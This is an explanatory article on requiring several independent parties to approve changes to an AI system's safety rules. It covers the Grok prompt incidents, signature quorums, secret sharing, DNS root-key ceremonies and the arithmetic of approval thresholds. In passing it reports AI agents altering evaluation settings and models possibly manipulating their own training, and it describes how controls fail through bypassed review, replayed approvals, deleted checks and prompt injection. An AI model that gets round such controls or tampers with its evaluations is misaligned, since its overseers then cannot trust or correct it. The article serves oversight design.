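# Multi-party approval of changes to an AI system's safety rules

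## The safety rules of an AI system and who can change them

Multi-party approval of changes to an AI system's safety rules means that several independent people or institutions must agree before anyone can alter the rules that limit what the system does. Election authorities, internet infrastructure operators and blockchain designers have used this kind of shared control for years, but in AI it is still mostly a proposal. The companies behind the best-known assistants write their own rules and decide on their own when to change them.

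An assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a model, which is a large neural network trained to produce text and carry out tasks, and the ordinary software around it. Training builds some limits on the assistant's behaviour into the model. Other limits are in the surrounding software, often in a file that an engineer can edit. The term *safety configuration* means every editable rule or setting that limits what the system does, whether it is in the model or the software.

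### The layers of a safety configuration

Most of a safety configuration consists of five layers, which differ in how soon a change takes effect and how many people can make one.

| Layer | What it does | When a change takes effect | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI constitution | Sets out in writing the values and rules that a developer trains a model to follow | After further training, so typically weeks or months later | The developer's staff who write the document and run the training |
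| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of every conversation | From the next conversation, perhaps minutes after the edit | Any employee with write access to the file; businesses that build on the model add prompts of their own |
| Filters | Check requests and answers with separate programs, and block some of them | Within minutes for a setting or an exemption, later if engineers must retrain the filter | The developer's safety and engineering teams |
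| Tool permissions | Determine which actions the model may take, such as running code or sending email | At once | The business that runs the assistant, and often the user |
| Risk thresholds | Fix the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards | At the next decision to train or release a model | Senior management |

In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) minimally defines a constitution as a description of the values and behaviour that a developer intends for an AI system. Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's assistant Claude, explains that a developer can give the text to the model as instructions, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data. When a constitution is used for training, editing it does not change a model already in service. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach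 to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes its own constitution, the Model Spec, up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and that training may lag behind the text. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that an edit carries through to everything a future model learns. Undoing a bad line in a constitution may therefore take another round of training, whereas a bad line in a system prompt can simply be deleted.

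An AI company can change its filters and thresholds with little formality. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals, mentions that trusted users can have exemptions from its classifiers, the filters that guard against misuse of its models. A *loosening change*, one that lets the system do more, may therefore consist of adding a customer to a list. (A *tightening change* lets the system do less.) Anthropic (2023) keeps its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The company published each with a redline, a copy that marks every alteration, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

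The layers also overlap. Someone who cannot get a clause removed from the constitution may be able to get around it with instructions in the system prompt, so an approval rule that covers only one layer may be bypassed through another. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment does not physically prevent an employee from doing so.

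### The Grok incidents

The best public record of system prompts going wrong concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Grok answers questions on X, the social network that Musk also owns.

In February 2025 Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI engineering lead Igor Babuschkin said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. xAI reverted the change as soon as users began to point it out. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, the company also said that the person responsible was a former OpenAI employee, but this does not explain how one employee could rewrite the prompt of a public product.

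It happened again three months later. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement the next day, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". In code review, a second engineer checks a change before it goes live, so xAI already had something like a two-person rule, but an employee could evidently bypass it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

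xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, along with a log of changes. It promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers round the clock. Publication and monitoring both work after the fact, by shortening the life of a bad edit. Only the additional checks would stand between an employee and the live prompt, and xAI did not say who would do the checking.

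xAI made the next change openly. Musk had complained in June 2025 that Grok parroted the established media, and in early July xAI updated it. The company added a line to the prompt on GitHub telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line. In its apology of 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the model itself. It said the update had run for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The new line was public on GitHub before the worst posts appeared, but publishing it did not prevent them.

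The edit of 14 May broke xAI's own rules, and a stricter internal review might well have caught it. Internal review is of little use against a change like the July update, which xAI itself made in a direction that its owner had publicly called for, even if nobody at the company wanted the result. Reviewers employed by the company can stop an edit that their employer would disown, but an owner who wants a change can order them to approve it or can replace them. This is the main reason to seek some of the approvals from outside the company.

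Later trouble with Grok has mostly been of this second kind, or has not involved edits at all. Around New Year 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Techdirt writers Masnick and Bode say that Musk joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on such a picture and answering "perfect". After the press reported that users were doing this to children, Musk warned that anyone using Grok that way would "suffer consequences". IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June still found explicit images on the platform. New Mexico has since sued Musk and xAI. According to the summary in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the complaint accuses Grok of producing sexual pictures of actual New Mexico children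 and alleges that employees' warnings went unheeded. No court has yet tested those claims.

In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) traces them to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Nobody edits the safety configuration in such an attack, so no approval rule would catch it.

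The remedies of May 2025 may have fixed the narrow fault they addressed, since none of these later episodes looks like a repeat of the 3:15 AM edit. But they could not help with a change that the company itself wanted, or with warnings that it chose not to act on.

Unauthorised changes can come from AI systems as well as people. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of AI agents altering evaluation settings at the company in July 2026. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for signs that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have manipulated training.

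### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

System prompts are only one layer, and less is public about constitutions. McMullan and Frazier find that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify values for use in training. They do not count xAI's prompts.

OpenAI discloses more about its procedure. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates, according to OpenAI. Dozens of people have contributed text. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 members of the public reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and early results led to some modifications. The public was only consulted, however. The stakeholders who approve changes appear to be employees, judging by the functions OpenAI names (research, engineering, product, safety,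 policy, legal and so on), and the company does not disclose how many of them must agree or whether any one of them can block a change.

At Anthropic, the approver is harder to identify. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, gives final authority on safety to the company's "official processes for legitimate decision-making". It also includes an unusual provision that if an individual or group inside Anthropic tries to bypass the official processes for deciding how to train, oversee or correct Claude, they can no longer legitimately instruct it, and Claude should not support their efforts. This in effect makes the model a check on rogue insiders, but it is doubtful how much that helps, since a model usually cannot tell a properly approved instruction from a forged one.

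In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes to the constitution or who has to approve them. He thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, and asks only for a small commitment: that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, its primary author, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and say so publicly if it overrides either. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues more bluntly that, under the constitution, Anthropic decides. On that view, the document's thoroughness is part of the problem, because it makes questions look settled that legislatures and the public ought to keep open.

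Outsiders can see changes to the constitution, but with a delay. Anthropic used to promise to publish an updated version within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Since July 2026 it has counted the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, so a model may be in use for three months before the public can read the rules that shaped it. In *Previous goals*, Anthropic also reserves the right to train on additional, unpublished guidelines that are consistent with the constitution. For a time the company checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, but it stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

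Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec each cover only part of what the company makes. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. Carlsmith concedes that it does not cover all models, and would ideally want a constitution to extend to models used only inside a company and to "helpful-only" research models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. The Model Spec describes OpenAI's models but not the rest of the product, such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Outside approvers with authority over either document would therefore have no say over much of what that company runs.

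### Validators, quorums and the argument for shared approval

Under shared approval, a change to the safety configuration takes effect only when enough *validators* have agreed to it. A validator is a person, institution or program whose approval counts. The *quorum* is the number of approvals a change needs, usually written as k-of-n, which means that at least k of the n validators must approve. An *approval rule* specifies who the validators are, how many must approve, and whether any of them has a veto.

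An invented case will make this concrete. A company runs an assistant that many laboratories use, and five validators vote on changes to its rules:

- the company's own safety lead;
- a mission trustee, whose duty is to the company's stated purpose and not to its profits;
- an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities;
- a government institute for AI safety;
- a civil-society body that speaks for the people the assistant affects.

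Suppose the rule is 3-of-5, meaning that three of the five validators must approve a change. Customers complain that the assistant refuses too many questions about pathogens, and the sales team proposes relaxing the filter. The safety lead approves, and the trustee does too after hearing that a rival's product is less strict. The company still has to persuade at least one of the three outside validators, who will want to know which questions the relaxed filter would let through.

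Under this arrangement, the edit made at 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025 would have had no approvals. The computers running the assistant would have rejected it, provided that they refuse any configuration without a quorum of signatures. The July update would have had the company's approval but would still have been at least one vote short. The arrangement would not address the failure to act on warnings that New Mexico alleges in its complaint, because validators who can only approve or refuse what the company proposes cannot make it tighten a rule.

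The argument for such an arrangement has four premises.

1. A bad change to a safety configuration can do serious harm quickly, before anyone notices it and reverses it.
2. Any single controller of the configuration may err, may act under coercion, or may put its own interests first.
3. Requiring several independent approvals makes it less likely that a bad change takes effect. (Validators are independent to the degree that one's failure makes another's no more likely.)
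4. The delay and deadlock that the requirement brings cost less than the harm it prevents.

If all four premises hold for some class of changes, no single party, including the developer, should be able to make those changes alone. Someone can accept the first two premises and still dispute the conclusion, either because the five validators might all fail together or because a broken filter might stay broken while they confer.

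## How keys and signatures enforce shared approval

A company can adopt a 3-of-5 rule as a written procedure that tells staff to collect three approvals before they edit the live configuration. It can also program the computers that run the assistant to refuse any configuration without three approvals. The difference matters most when someone tries to bypass the rule. The employee who got around xAI's code review in May 2025 needed only access to the prompt. To get past a machine check, the same employee would also have needed the reviewers' keys or control of the program that counted approvals.

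The machine check allows no exceptions, which is a drawback in an emergency. If only two validators respond on a Sunday night and more are required, the computers will reject an urgent repair just as they would reject sabotage.

### One change, step by step

Suppose the five-party assistant's rules are in a single file, now at version 41, and the company proposes version 42, which relaxes the pathogen filter.

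The validators first need to be sure that they are all approving the same text. They can check this with a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, the file's *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The company sends version 42 to all five validators, and each validator's own computer calculates the hash. If the hashes match, the validators can be confident that they have the same file. If the company calculated the hashes for them, they might read one file and approve another.

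A validator approves by making a *digital signature*. Each validator has two matching numbers, a secret key and a public key that anyone may have. The validator's software combines the secret key with the hash to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches this hash and this validator, but cannot work out the secret key or forge the validator's signature on anything else. A signature on version 42 is therefore not valid for version 43, even if the two differ by a single word.

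The safety lead, the trustee and the outside evaluator sign. The company sends the file and the three signatures to the serving system, meaning the computers that run the model. The serving system already has the five public keys and a note of the version in use. It then does the following:

1. It calculates the hash of the file it has received.
2. It tests each signature against that hash and the five public keys, and discards any that fail.
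3. It counts the validators behind the remaining signatures, so that two signatures from the safety lead count once.
4. It compares the version number in the file with the version in use.
5. If it has counted at least three validators and the version number is higher, it loads the file. Otherwise it keeps version 41 and records the refusal.

The version number prevents *replay*, in which an attacker resends an old message that was validly signed. Suppose the relaxed filter causes problems, and the validators approve version 43 to restore the old limits. Their signatures on version 42 are still valid, so without step 4, anyone who kept a copy could send it again and loosen the filter. The attacker cannot write a higher number into the file, because that would change the hash. The file should also name the system it is meant for. Otherwise, an approval for a closed test model could be replayed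 on the public one.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a system in which people sign to restart an AI agent that has halted. The checking program accepted only records made within the previous five minutes. When Fernandez submitted one valid record 1,000 times inside that window, the program accepted it every time. Once the program also stored the identifier of each accepted record, it accepted the first submission and refused the other 999.

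Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, tried to install outdated but correctly signed software on robots. The installer blocked none of the attempts when it had no minimum version number, and 966 out of 1,000 when it had one. The other 34 got through because their version labels contained stray spaces or pre-release suffixes, which the installer compared incorrectly. Using plain whole numbers for versions would probably have prevented these failures.

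### Separate signatures, shared secrets and threshold signatures

In the walk-through, each validator has a complete key and the serving system counts separate signatures. This is the simplest construction, and it leaves a record of who approved. It also makes special rules easy to enforce. For example, if the government institute has a veto, the serving system can require the institute's signature. The extra signatures add little time or data. Qin and colleagues found that checking three signatures took 2.46 times as long as checking one, but one check took only about 80 millionths of a second, so nobody running an assistant would notice the delay. The signature file grew from 457 to 1,200 bytes.

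The alternative is to divide a single group key among the validators. Adi Shamir published the classic method, now called *Shamir secret sharing*, in 1979. It relies on the fact that determining a straight line takes two points.

Here is a 2-of-3 example. The secret is 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 13, which means that after each calculation only the remainder on division by 13 counts. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line f(x) = 9 + 5x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each of the three holders receives the height at a different point:

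- holder 1 receives 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves 1;
- holder 2 receives 9 + 10 = 19, which leaves 6;
- holder 3 receives 9 + 15 = 24, which leaves 11.

If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 10 over two steps, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from holder 1's point gives 1 − 5 = −4, and adding 13 gives 9, the secret. Holder 2 alone cannot work out the secret, because each of the 13 possible secrets fits that holder's share with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random. For example, a secret of 4 fits if the slope is 1, and a secret of 2 fits if the slope is 2. The modulus has to be a prime number for this to work in general, and real systems use primes with dozens of digits. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer draws a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

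Shamir's method protects a key well while nobody is using it. To sign with the key, however, the holders must combine their shares on one computer, which then briefly holds the whole key. Someone who controls that computer can copy the key and use it to sign any file without the validators. The five-party arrangement would therefore have a single point of failure, and adding more parties would not remove it. The dealer is another weak point, having known the key from the start.

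A *threshold signature* lets the holders sign without rebuilding the key. Each holder calculates part of the signature from their own share, and anybody can add the parts together. The small numbers above show why this works. For holders 1 and 2, the secret always equals twice the first share minus the second, which here is 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 9 modulo 13. In Schnorr signatures, named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, the signer has to multiply the secret key by a public number derived partly from the message. If that number is 4, a signer with the whole key would calculate 4 × 9 = 36, or 10 modulo 13. Holder 1 can instead calculate 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, and holder 2 can calculate 4 × (−6) = −24, or 2 modulo 13. These parts also add up to 10, and no computer has ever held the secret key.

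In this bare form, anyone who saw holder 1's part could divide out the known factors and learn the share. In real schemes, each holder therefore adds a fresh random number to their part and publishes a related value so that the checker can account for it. FROST is a well-known scheme of this kind, and its holders can also generate their shares jointly, without a dealer. Qin and colleagues point out that FROST produces one signature of constant size, but the holders have to exchange messages both to create the key and to sign. Qin and colleagues judged that this extra communication was not justified for the robot sites they had in mind.

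| Construction | What each validator holds | Does one computer ever hold the group's whole key? | Does the signature show who approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | A complete key of their own | No, because there is no group key | Yes |
| Shamir sharing, then an ordinary signature | A share of the group key | Yes, each time the holders sign | No |
| Threshold signature such as FROST | A share of the group key | No, provided the holders create their shares jointly | No |

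For five validators and one assistant, separate signatures seem better because the public can see who agreed to a change, and the company can replace a validator by replacing one public key. Threshold signing is better where the checking device has room for only one public key, or where validators have reason to fear pressure if their votes are known. Shamir sharing suits backups, which people rarely need to open.

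### What researchers have built and tested

Researchers have built most of the parts needed for shared approval, although each for a somewhat different purpose. The oldest relevant design, which predates today's AI assistants, is PALÆMON, a program that gives other programs passwords and encryption keys. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes it. One user was a company that sold machine-learning software to customers it did not trust with its code, and who did not trust it with their data. PALÆMON keeps a written policy for each application that defines which software may receive which secrets, and a *policy board* must approve any attempt to read or change that policy.

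The board works much like the five validators. PALÆMON contacts an approval service for each member, verifies the member's certificate and asks for a decision. A member may be a person, who should log in with two proofs of identity, one of them biometric, or a program that inspects source code. Some members can have a veto. The usual threshold is f + 1 approvals, where f is the largest number of members who might be careless or malicious at the same time, so at least one approval comes from a member who is neither. By that reasoning, a 3-of-5 rule can withstand two careless or malicious validators, though other considerations also affect the choice of k and n. Gregor and colleagues report that, in practice, the convention was for every member to approve.

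PALÆMON also addresses a weakness in the version check. The serving system has to store the number of the version in use, so an attacker who restores an old copy of the whole disk also restores the old number. PALÆMON guards against this with a counter in the processor hardware that can only go up. When the program starts, it compares the counter with a number in its database and stops if they differ. If they agree, it raises the counter by one, and it updates the database to match only during an orderly shutdown. The program therefore will not start with an old copy of the database. It also will not restart after a power cut, which Gregor and colleagues accept because they treat a crash as an attack.

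*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies signed rules directly to an AI system. Its main example is a self-driving car, in which a small program called the rule enforcement module sits between the AI and the steering, motors and brakes. The module's rules go through nearly the same steps as version 42. The signer plugs in a USB device containing the key, and an offline terminal calculates the hash and has the device sign it. Somebody then copies the rules and signature to the module, which checks the signature and version number before loading the rules. When Wang and colleagues tampered with the rule file, the operating system blocked access to it and logged the attempt. It also blocked an altered copy of the module from running.

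The prototype, however, had one signer for the rules. Wang and colleagues mention in a single sentence that M out of N authorised people could sign instead, but they did not test this. They also claim that the design would hold against an AI of unlimited intelligence. This goes too far, because the signatures rely on mathematical problems that no known method solves in a reasonable time but that nobody has proved to be hard. Wang and colleagues also assume that the AI cannot physically attack the hardware and that people can write adequate rules.

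Fernandez tested a design with several signers, in which each person signs a record containing the evidence about why an agent halted and the decision on what to do next. One possible decision is to recalibrate the agent, which changes the baseline that limits it, so the design comes fairly close to approving a change of rules. Fernandez registered three signers and ran seven scenarios of 1,000 events each. In three scenarios, enough genuine signatures arrived, and the program accepted every record. In two, too few arrived, and it accepted none. In the last two, a simulated attacker with one of the two required keys either forged the second signature or submitted the first one twice. None of these 2,000 attempts succeeded.

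Qin and colleagues designed their quorum for cases in which a robot's manufacturer, its owner and a regulator must all agree before anyone installs a new skill. They ran 15,000 simulated attacks against installers that required one signature, two of three, or three of three. All three settings stopped every forged or altered package and every package from an unknown or dismissed publisher. Requiring more signatures did not improve the results because one was enough to stop these attacks. The quorum would help if an attacker obtained a trusted publisher's key, but the trials did not include that case.

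These results are useful mainly for checking the programming. The mathematics already implies that a forged signature will fail, so a successful attack would most likely have meant a bug, like the misread version labels. The tests don't show whether signers judge well, because no one in either experiment decided whether a change was safe. Fernandez acknowledges that a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the record will pass. The signature then proves whose key approved the decision, which may deter people who expect to answer for their decisions. It offers less protection against a stolen key or a signer who was misled.

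### Shared custody of the internet's root key

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is a key that protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. The signatures form a chain that starts with the key signing key (KSK) of the root zone, the list from which all other names descend. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026), a presentation by a member of ICANN's staff, calls this key "the single trust anchor" of the system. ICANN is the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, and its affiliate PTI operates the key as part of a set of functions known as IANA.

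PTI keeps the key in tamper-resistant signing devices at two secure sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven *crypto officers* to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each site has its own seven officers, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries. Another seven people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five can reconstruct that key. This is secret sharing of Shamir's general type, used appropriately as a last resort.

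Each officer carries a metal key to a deposit box at the site, not the signing key itself. The box holds a smart card. At a *key ceremony*, staff insert three of these cards into the device one at a time, and enough officers must stay in the room while the device is active. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it, so security depends on who holds the metal keys and who is watching.

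An administrator runs the ceremony, and besides the officers, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) provides for internal, external and staff witnesses. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*, PTI afterwards publishes the script, audit logs, photographs and third-party audit certificates. A ceremony typically lasts three to four hours. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that PTI calls more than three officers each time in case a flight is late, so an average officer travels once or twice a year. The holders of backup shares travel less, but must prove every year that they still have their shares. Three of them have served since 2010.

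PTI has also had to plan for officers who cannot attend at all. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it amended the policy so that staff could prepare signatures further ahead if they doubted that later ceremonies could take place. PTI stores these signatures until they are due. PTI, the organisation that runs the root zone's other signing key, and senior management at both must agree to the exception.

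The key itself has been changed twice under this arrangement. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption from the first change, in October 2018. For the second, PTI published the new key in January 2025, 21 months ahead, to give computers around the world time to start trusting it. Many do so automatically after seeing for a while that the old key has signed the new one. The switch took place on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned, though it was still assessing problems reported by some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

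Shared custody can evidently work for 16 years with volunteers on several continents, without locking everyone out. But the crypto officers have an easier task than the five validators of an AI system's rules would. The officers attest that a ceremony followed its script but do not decide which names belong in the root zone, and the policy allows the key to sign only the zone's list of keys. The validators would have to judge whether a relaxed filter is safe, perhaps every week and at short notice, whereas a key ceremony may need 30 days' notice.

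The officers also depend on the organisation they watch. PTI owns or controls the buildings, the safes and the signing devices, and a committee overseeing the operation can amend the policy that requires three of the seven officers. In 2008 the US government had the option of a more dispersed system, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which two or more separate operators would each have held a share of the root key and a set number of them (M of N) would have been needed to sign. The system that came into use lets outsiders stop a signature but leaves the equipment with one operator. An AI company that invites outside validators but runs the serving system itself would be in much the same position as PTI.

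### What a signed rule file leaves uncontrolled

The assistant's behaviour can change even if all the keys are safe and the serving system has never loaded a file without three signatures. The company might retrain the model so that it responds differently to the same instructions, or run a second copy on computers that do not check signatures. An administrator of the serving system might also delete the check or add their own public keys. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this last weakness in their robots, because anyone who can write to the folder of trusted keys can authorise themselves.

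Retraining is the hardest of these to handle because the link between text and behaviour is already loose. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that system prompts give only weak guarantees. An instruction's effect can vary with its wording, the length of the conversation and the model that receives it. A company could also show regulators a well-written prompt while using fine-tuning, a short course of further training, to make the model behave differently. They warn that checking the text alone leads to "certification of intent rather than performance".

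The car in *Governable AI* has less of this problem because its rules are exact ("if the steering angle exceeds the maximum, set it to the maximum") and an ordinary program applies them to each command. In a test of route planning across a grid, the language model GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 10 per cent of the largest maps when it worked alone, and on all of them when the module rejected illegal moves and prompted it to try again. Signing exact rules fixes what the module will let through, while signing a sentence like "do not help with dangerous pathogens" fixes only the wording.

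Validators can narrow the gap by signing the model's *weights* as well as text. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The signed file could include a hash of the weights, and the serving system could refuse to load any others. Retraining would then always need a new approval. But nobody can read weights the way they read a rule, so the hash shows only that the model is the one the validators approved, not how it will behave. Compressing a model to make it run faster also changes the hash, so validators may receive many requests about harmless changes and begin to approve them without checking.

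The weights are more informative when test results accompany them. The outside evaluator could test a particular model with a particular rule file and sign a report containing the hashes of both. The other validators would then be approving a combination that someone has tested. Neumann and colleagues want tests for unsafe answers and needless refusals, repeated whenever the prompt or its setting changes. Even so, users will ask questions that the tests didn't cover. A company could also submit one model for testing and release another, which is a good reason for the serving system to compare the hashes itself.

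Validators could also give their approval earlier, by signing the training recipe, meaning the data, the code, the constitution and the method of scoring answers. This is the natural point to check a constitution, since it has its main effect during training. The training computers could require signatures from a quorum before starting. But the same recipe can produce different models, because training involves chance. The data are also far too extensive for five validators to read, and few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run to confirm that the company followed the recipe. Signing the recipe therefore makes sense only together with tests of the finished model.

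A public log of changes makes secret edits harder to hide. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. Fernandez tampered with a log of this kind 500 times, using five methods, and the checking program detected every attempt. However, that log depended on a secret held by its operator, who could have altered past entries and recalculated the whole chain. Giving copies to outsiders would prevent this, and Fernandez suggests using a public log where several organisations are involved. Neumann and colleagues also propose that the documentation give the reasons for each change and show who took part in approving it. Someone could still make a change without logging it, unless the serving system refuses everything that is not in the log. Even a complete log may not prevent harm, as xAI's published prompt showed in July 2025.

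None of this helps if the company secretly removes the program that checks signatures. *Hardware attestation* is meant to reveal that. A chip in the server calculates hashes of the software as it starts, and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in. A validator anywhere can compare the report with the approved version. PALÆMON releases secrets only to software that passes this comparison. The comparison took about 15 milliseconds in Gregor and colleagues' measurements. An AI company could use the same method to keep a model's weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to servers that run the signature check, so that a stolen copy of the encrypted weights would be useless without the key.

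The guarantee depends on the chip's security, but Gregor and colleagues do not account for side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as the timing of a calculation, and Wang and colleagues do not account for physical tampering. These omissions are serious when the company that the validators are supposed to check keeps the server in its own building. The company also trained the model, so it has probably had the unencrypted weights at some point and may still have a copy. An attestation report covers only the machine that produced it, so it would not reveal a second machine running the same weights without the check. Rules built into the AI chips might cover that second machine, but someone would have to approve updates to those rules too.

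## How many approvals to require

The serving system only counts signatures, so someone has to set how many it requires. Whatever the number, the rule can pass a harmful change or block a good one. If validators vote as before, requiring more approvals lets fewer harmful changes through but blocks more good ones. The best number therefore depends on how likely validators are to be dishonest, unreachable or mistaken.

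### Dishonest and absent validators

Suppose that up to f of the n validators are dishonest and will do whatever causes the most trouble, whether that means approving a harmful change or refusing a good one. Suppose also that up to u others are unavailable, for example because of illness or a lost key, and so approve nothing.

To stop the dishonest validators from passing a harmful change alone, the rule has to ask for at least one more approval than they can give, as PALÆMON's usual threshold does:

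k ≥ f + 1

When a good change comes up, the dishonest validators refuse it and the absent ones do not answer. That leaves n − f − u validators who can approve it, and the rule cannot ask for more than that:

k ≤ n − f − u

Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 is no greater than n − f − u, which means that

n ≥ 2f + u + 1

Each dishonest validator raises the minimum group size by two and each absent one raises it by only one, because a dishonest validator can approve a bad change as well as withhold approval from a good one. With one of each (f = u = 1), the group needs at least four members. In a group of four, k, the number of approvals required, must be 2, so the rule is 2-of-4.

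Under a 2-of-4 rule, however, two validators can pass a change that the other two have examined and refused. The two pairs could also sign different versions of the same file, both numbered 42. A single serving system would load whichever came first and reject the other, but a company with servers in several places might run both. Requiring approval from more than half of the validators prevents both versions from being approved unless someone signs both. To require a majority and still cope with one dishonest and one absent member, a group needs at least five validators, with a 3-of-5 rule.

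By the same arithmetic, the three-of-seven rule for the internet's root key can cope with two dishonest officers and two missing ones.

### The lost key in the IACR election

If every validator must approve a change, a single missing validator blocks it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had a similar rule in its 2025 election for three directors and four officers. Members voted between 17 October and 16 November using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and Helios required all three parts.

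On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part through "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had uploaded theirs, but nobody could decrypt the result without the third. IACR voided the election and held a second one with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December.

The 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from reading individual votes or fixing the outcome. For the second run, the society adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees a written procedure. It also replaced Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost his key and resigned. The new rule allows for one lost key, but it also lets any two trustees do what the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader pointed this out in the comments on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Another reader suggested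 3-of-5, which would have kept the protection against any two trustees and allowed for two lost keys, but would have required finding two more trustees.

If each trustee has, say, a 2 per cent chance of losing a key during an election, and the losses are independent, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9 per cent of the time, almost three times as often as relying on a single trustee. A 2-of-3 rule fails 0.12 per cent of the time and a 3-of-5 rule less than 0.01 per cent.

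A lost key would do less damage to the assistant in the five-party example. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the assistant would keep using version 41 of its rules, but nobody could correct a fault in that version until somebody replaced the key.

### Honest mistakes

The inequalities take it for granted that honest validators judge correctly, which they sometimes will not.

Suppose each of the five validators approves a harmful change with probability 0.1 and a good one with probability 0.8. Suppose also that their votes are independent, which is optimistic, since validators who share a blind spot will tend to err together. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a harmful change passes only if all five validators approve it, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. Under a 1-of-5 rule, it passes if at least one validator approves it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

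For 3-of-5, the calculation adds the probabilities of three, four and five wrong approvals. There are ten ways to choose three validators out of five, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², which gives 0.81 per cent. Four wrong approvals add 0.045 per cent and five add 0.001 per cent, for a total of 0.86 per cent. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Approvals required | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that the rule blocks a good change |
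|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

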